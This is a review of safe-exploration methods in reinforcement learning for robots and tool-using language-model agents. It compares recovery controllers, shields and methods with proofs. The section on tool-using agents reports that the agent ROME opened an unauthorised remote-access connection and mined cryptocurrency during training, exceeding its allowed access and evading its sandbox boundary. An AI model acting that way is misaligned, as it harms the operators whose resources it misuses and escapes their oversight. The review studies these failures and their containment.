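According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), training a walking robot from scratch on hardware typically takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, to reach a stable gait, with someone always present to reset the robot. Nearly all researchers in the field therefore train in simulation first and then transfer the policy to the robot.

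Mestres and colleagues trained a small drone in simulation to hover at changing targets while obstacles flew at it. Their method kept the rate of safety violations low throughout training and earned about as much reward as PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Larger penalties made PPO unstable. A real drone using the trained policy then avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

Simulation avoids physical damage in early training, but the first real trial can still go wrong. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that corrects a simulator using sensor data from the real robot. The method failed on Digit, a humanoid, because the robot fell when it tried to walk backwards. The data contained no valid backward steps, and the method could not find simulator settings that reproduced the fall.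 Adding the falls to the data didn't help, because falls are too chaotic to match. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that robot hands still need some learning on the real machine, even with an accurate simulator, when the hand, the task or the controls are new.

Several recent studies have counted unsafe events during training. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot learned to insert a USB plug in three separate three-hour sessions for each method. Over the full sessions, SEVI had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than SQRL, an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. The robot had demonstrations and a recovery policy from the start. *SLowRL* (2026) fine-tuned a four-legged robot on hardware for 60 minutes, with a filter that handed control to a cautious recovery policy when necessary. It reports almost no safety violations and 46.5% less fine-tuning time than with standard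 PPO.

Other studies count how often a person has to step in. On five tasks with a robot arm, *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with HiL-SERL, an established method for learning under supervision, and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. An intervention rate measures the supervisor's workload and is a poor substitute for a count of accidents, because it can fall when the robot needs less correction or when the supervisor misses more problems.

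The largest reductions come from a simulation in *SafeExplorer*, where Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) paired the learner with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer chose. Some of the actions in the data are therefore the controller's, but a standard update would treat them as the learner's own. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the update is correct on average if it adjusts only the probabilities of the learner's own actions while still counting the reward from the whole episode.

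During training, the method had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on the four-legged Ant and 21 times fewer on a simulated Unitree Go1 robot. The theorem is about the accuracy of the update, but the number of falls depends on the recovery controller. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. The comparison assumes that the controller already exists, so these ratios leave out any falls while it was being trained.

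### Language-model agents with tools

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and operate software. These agents practise with real tools and servers, so they can do damage while they learn. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports two such cases from the training of an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud, in which the agent took actions its tasks did not require. In one, it opened an unauthorised remote-access connection from a training server to an outside machine. In the other, it used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

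The developers learned of the violations from the cloud firewall's alerts. They first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training logs, they saw that the agent had started the tool calls behind the traffic. This is good evidence of where the traffic came from, but weaker evidence for the developers' conclusion that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. Establishing that would require a comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning.

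*Let It Flow* describes several containment measures:

- Each task runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps crashes and damaged files away from other tasks.
- Each sandbox has its own restrictions on network access.
- The agent's software can intercept destructive commands before they run.
- After the incidents, the developers wrote tasks with hidden security hazards, paired them with examples of safe solutions, and prepared both for further training.

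The last measure can make harmful actions less likely, but it doesn't limit them. The sandbox could in principle support a guarantee, though the incidents happened outside its intended boundary. Whether current training of this kind could meet a definition of safe exploration depends on which definition a developer chooses.

| Requirement | Could training of tool-using agents meet it now? |
|---|---|
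| Being able to return | Yes, for files inside a sandbox that the developer can restore. No, for data or messages that have left it |
| Never taking a listed harmful action | Only if the isolation makes that action impossible |
| A limit on average harm | Developers can measure it for events their monitors detect, but no current theorem guarantees it for these models |
| Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations | Only on a small scale, since ROME's training system can run tens of thousands of environments at once |

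Isolation works like the shield on the ledge and has the same weakness, because the developer has to know every way out. An agent with no network connection can't mine cryptocurrency for anyone outside, but it also can't download a software package it needs. Each exception the developer allows adds more possible outcomes.

### Did the methods with proofs do better?

Methods with proved guarantees did better in two of the four comparisons that are direct enough to use, and simple Lagrangian training did better in the other two. In Safety Gym, Lagrangian training kept the limit far better than CPO, whose original derivation includes a bound on how far an update can exceed it. In CRAX, Lagrangian training produced safe final policies on 23 tasks, against 14 for CRPO, which was introduced with a convergence guarantee. Neither guarantee covers every implementation choice made to run the method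 with a neural network.

The other two comparisons favour the methods with proofs. SB-TRPO provably converges to the best zero-cost policy in finite problems if it can compute its ideal update. The practical version had a larger share of violation-free episodes than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks. Chen and colleagues' barrier method also stayed within its limits far better than the primal-dual method. Both programs differed slightly from the ones in the proofs. For SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues estimated gradients from samples, but their theorem on the practical update assumes exact gradients. Chen and colleagues took their constants from measurements.

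Some of the theory's assumptions held only because the experimenters built them into the simulators, which reset after every fall and reported every cost. Other assumptions failed, because CPO's updates were not exact and ROME's boundary was not secure. In ActSafe's camera experiments, the assumption that its networks would disagree wherever they were wrong was at best roughly true.

The benchmarks also omit the assumption that the strongest theorems depend on most, which is that a safe policy is known at the start. Training usually starts from a random network with no such policy available, so the theorems that guarantee zero violations don't apply to these runs. Violations in these runs are therefore not evidence against the theorems, and the impossibility results would lead one to expect them.

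The studies with few accidents during training mostly gave the learner a fallback from the start. SLowRL and SafeExplorer used recovery policies. Oh and colleagues used their learned filter, which had no formal guarantee but worked on tasks with more than 40 observed quantities. In these experiments, a working fallback seems to have mattered more than a proof about the learning algorithm, although the comparison isn't controlled because the tasks and measures differ.

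A good fallback is hardest to build for tasks that require physical contact. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a shield's guarantees depend on how accurate its simplified model is, and an accurate model is difficult to build when a robot handles objects. Human supervisors can take over in such cases, but this provides no formal guarantee.
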